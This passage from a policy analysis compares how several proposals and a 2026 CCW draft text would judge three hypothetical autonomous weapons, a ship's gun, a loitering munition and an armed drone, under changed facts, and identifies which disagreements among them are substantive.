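Boulanin and colleagues think weapons aimed at people probably need supervision, or even direct control, in all circumstances, but Weapon C loses its supervisor whenever the enemy jams the link. The ICRC now wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The rules it considers at risk include the prohibition on denying quarter (refusing to spare enemies who surrender).

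The CCW text contains no such ban. The drone is "not allowed" only because the text repeats existing duties, including the duty not to attack civilians. A government that claimed its drone could identify soldiers reliably would have a much better chance of defending it under this text than under the ICRC's proposal.

Crootof's "no verdict" does not imply tolerance of the drone, which IHL would forbid. Her floor limits how states may define human control, but it does not decide which attacks are lawful. Similarly, a legal adviser in Ekelhof's targeting process ought to stop the mission, but the reason would have to come from the law, not from Ekelhof's account of control.

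### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows how the verdicts change when civilian ships sail near the gun, when the munition has a twenty-minute limit, or when the drone has a reliable link and needs a person's approval for each strike. All the new verdicts are inferred.

| Proposal | A with civilian ships nearby | B limited to twenty minutes | C with a reliable link and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
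| **ICRAC** | Not allowed | No change | Allowed with conditions |
| **Crootof** | No verdict | No change | No change |
| **Ekelhof** | No change | No change | No change |
| **SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin and colleagues)** | No change | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions |
| **Amoroso and Tamburrini** | Not allowed | No change | No change |
| **Kwik** | No change | No change | Allowed with conditions |
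| **2026 CCW text** | No change | No change | No verdict |

**Civilian ships near the gun.** The gun still fires only at objects that fly like missiles, so the new danger comes mainly from stray rounds and debris. ICRAC tolerated such guns on the condition that their surroundings were uncluttered, which is no longer true here. Crootof's floor protects both the ship's crew and the passengers on a passing ferry, but she does not explain how to weigh one against the other. Under Boulanin and colleagues' proposal, the gun could stay in use with an added exclusion zone or blocks on certain directions of fire. The commander in Kwik's proposal could take the same measures.

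Amoroso and Tamburrini's position is unclear here. Their sample rule permits supervision only in "sufficiently structured" surroundings, and a busy shipping lane probably fails that test. But their list of possible exceptions includes one for defensive weapons that doesn't mention the surroundings. The table follows the sample rule. Under the other version, their verdict does not change.

Limiting the munition's search to twenty minutes reduces the chance that something unexpected enters the area, but it changes only one verdict. Boulanin and colleagues let strict limits make up for the lack of a link, so they might accept the munition if fresh surveillance showed that every radar was well away from homes.

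That condition would be hard to meet. If the area is a square, each side is 10 kilometres long, and a lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can cross it in twenty minutes. A radar that was in an empty field at launch could be beside a school almost anywhere in the square when the munition finds it. Its crew would normally have to stop and set up before switching it on, which helps a little. A smaller area would probably help more, as would evidence that the radar cannot move.

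Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably still refuse to exempt a munition that loiters for twenty minutes, since they do not exempt Brimstone even when it searches a marked area and cannot loiter. ICRAC still wants a means of aborting the attack, and Kwik remains undecided about whether one is necessary.

**Approval for the drone.** This change adds both a reliable link and a requirement for the operator's approval. With a reliable link but no approval requirement, the operator could veto attacks, which might satisfy Boulanin and colleagues if there were enough time to assess each person, but would not satisfy ICRAC or Amoroso and Tamburrini. With an approval requirement but an unreliable link, the drone would have to hold fire whenever the enemy jammed the link. Most of the protection for civilians therefore comes from requiring approval, while reliability mainly benefits the army that wants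 to use the drone.

Approval helps only if the operator can do more than confirm that the person has a rifle. ICRAC would want the operator to have a view of the surroundings and time to think. Boulanin and colleagues would treat the drone as remote-controlled if the operator deliberated about each person, and as autonomous if not.

The drone still does not meet Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard. They let a person merely approve a program's choice of human target in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas. In a town, their default requires the person to choose the target. The drone could meet that requirement if the screen showed several armed people and the operator selected one.

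The CCW text, by contrast, might no longer apply. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so a drone that cannot fire without approval falls outside it. If approval is only a setting that soldiers can turn off, the text still covers the drone, because the definition, as In den Bosch told the group, depends on what a weapon can do. Diplomats had reportedly removed the provision on human review of targets identified by AI, the one most relevant to a hurried operator approving a computer's suggestions. IHL would still apply to the attack.

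### Which disagreements are real

The clearest real disagreement is over whether control before launch can be enough. Suppose the munition searches one hilltop for five minutes, and its user knows that the only radar there belongs to the enemy and that no civilian can arrive in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept this attack because the limits make the choice of target traceable to a person. Their dispute with more permissive writers is about how tight the limits must be. ICRAC's list still forbids the attack because nobody can abort it, though the ability to abort seems to serve no purpose here. ICRAC's condition is too strict for this case but sensible for Weapon B as first described, when the user knows far less.

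Another real disagreement arises if the drone never mistakes who is a lawful target. Crootof would then have to reject any definition of control that excluded the drone if excluding it would lead to more deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini would exclude it anyway. Burri sees nothing disrespectful in a robot killing an enemy fighter on the basis of its programming, just as there is nothing inconsiderate about a lion hunting its prey. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that no one decides whether the target should live or die. Better test results could not settle this argument, because both sides can agree on the drone's accuracy.

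The proposals also differ over who decides doubtful cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let states agree on exceptions, but not for the munition, because nobody can approve or veto its attacks. Kwik would ask the commander to judge whether to launch it, and the CCW text leaves the matter largely to each government. Two governments with the same munition and the same intelligence could therefore both read the text correctly and still reach opposite conclusions.

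Other differences are mostly in wording. ICRAC calls guns like Weapon A "not fully autonomous" and Crootof's test would make them "effectively autonomous", but both accept them in open sea. Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects, Kwik for predictability, and the CCW drafters for effects that people can anticipate and limit. For the munition, all three standards depend on what probability of an unlawful strike is acceptable, and none gives a figure.

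The choice between "judgement" and "control" is also sometimes only a difference in wording. An operator who studies each person before approving the drone's attack exercises both. The choice matters for the munition, because a rule that requires only judgement could permit the launch, while a rule that requires control throughout would forbid it.
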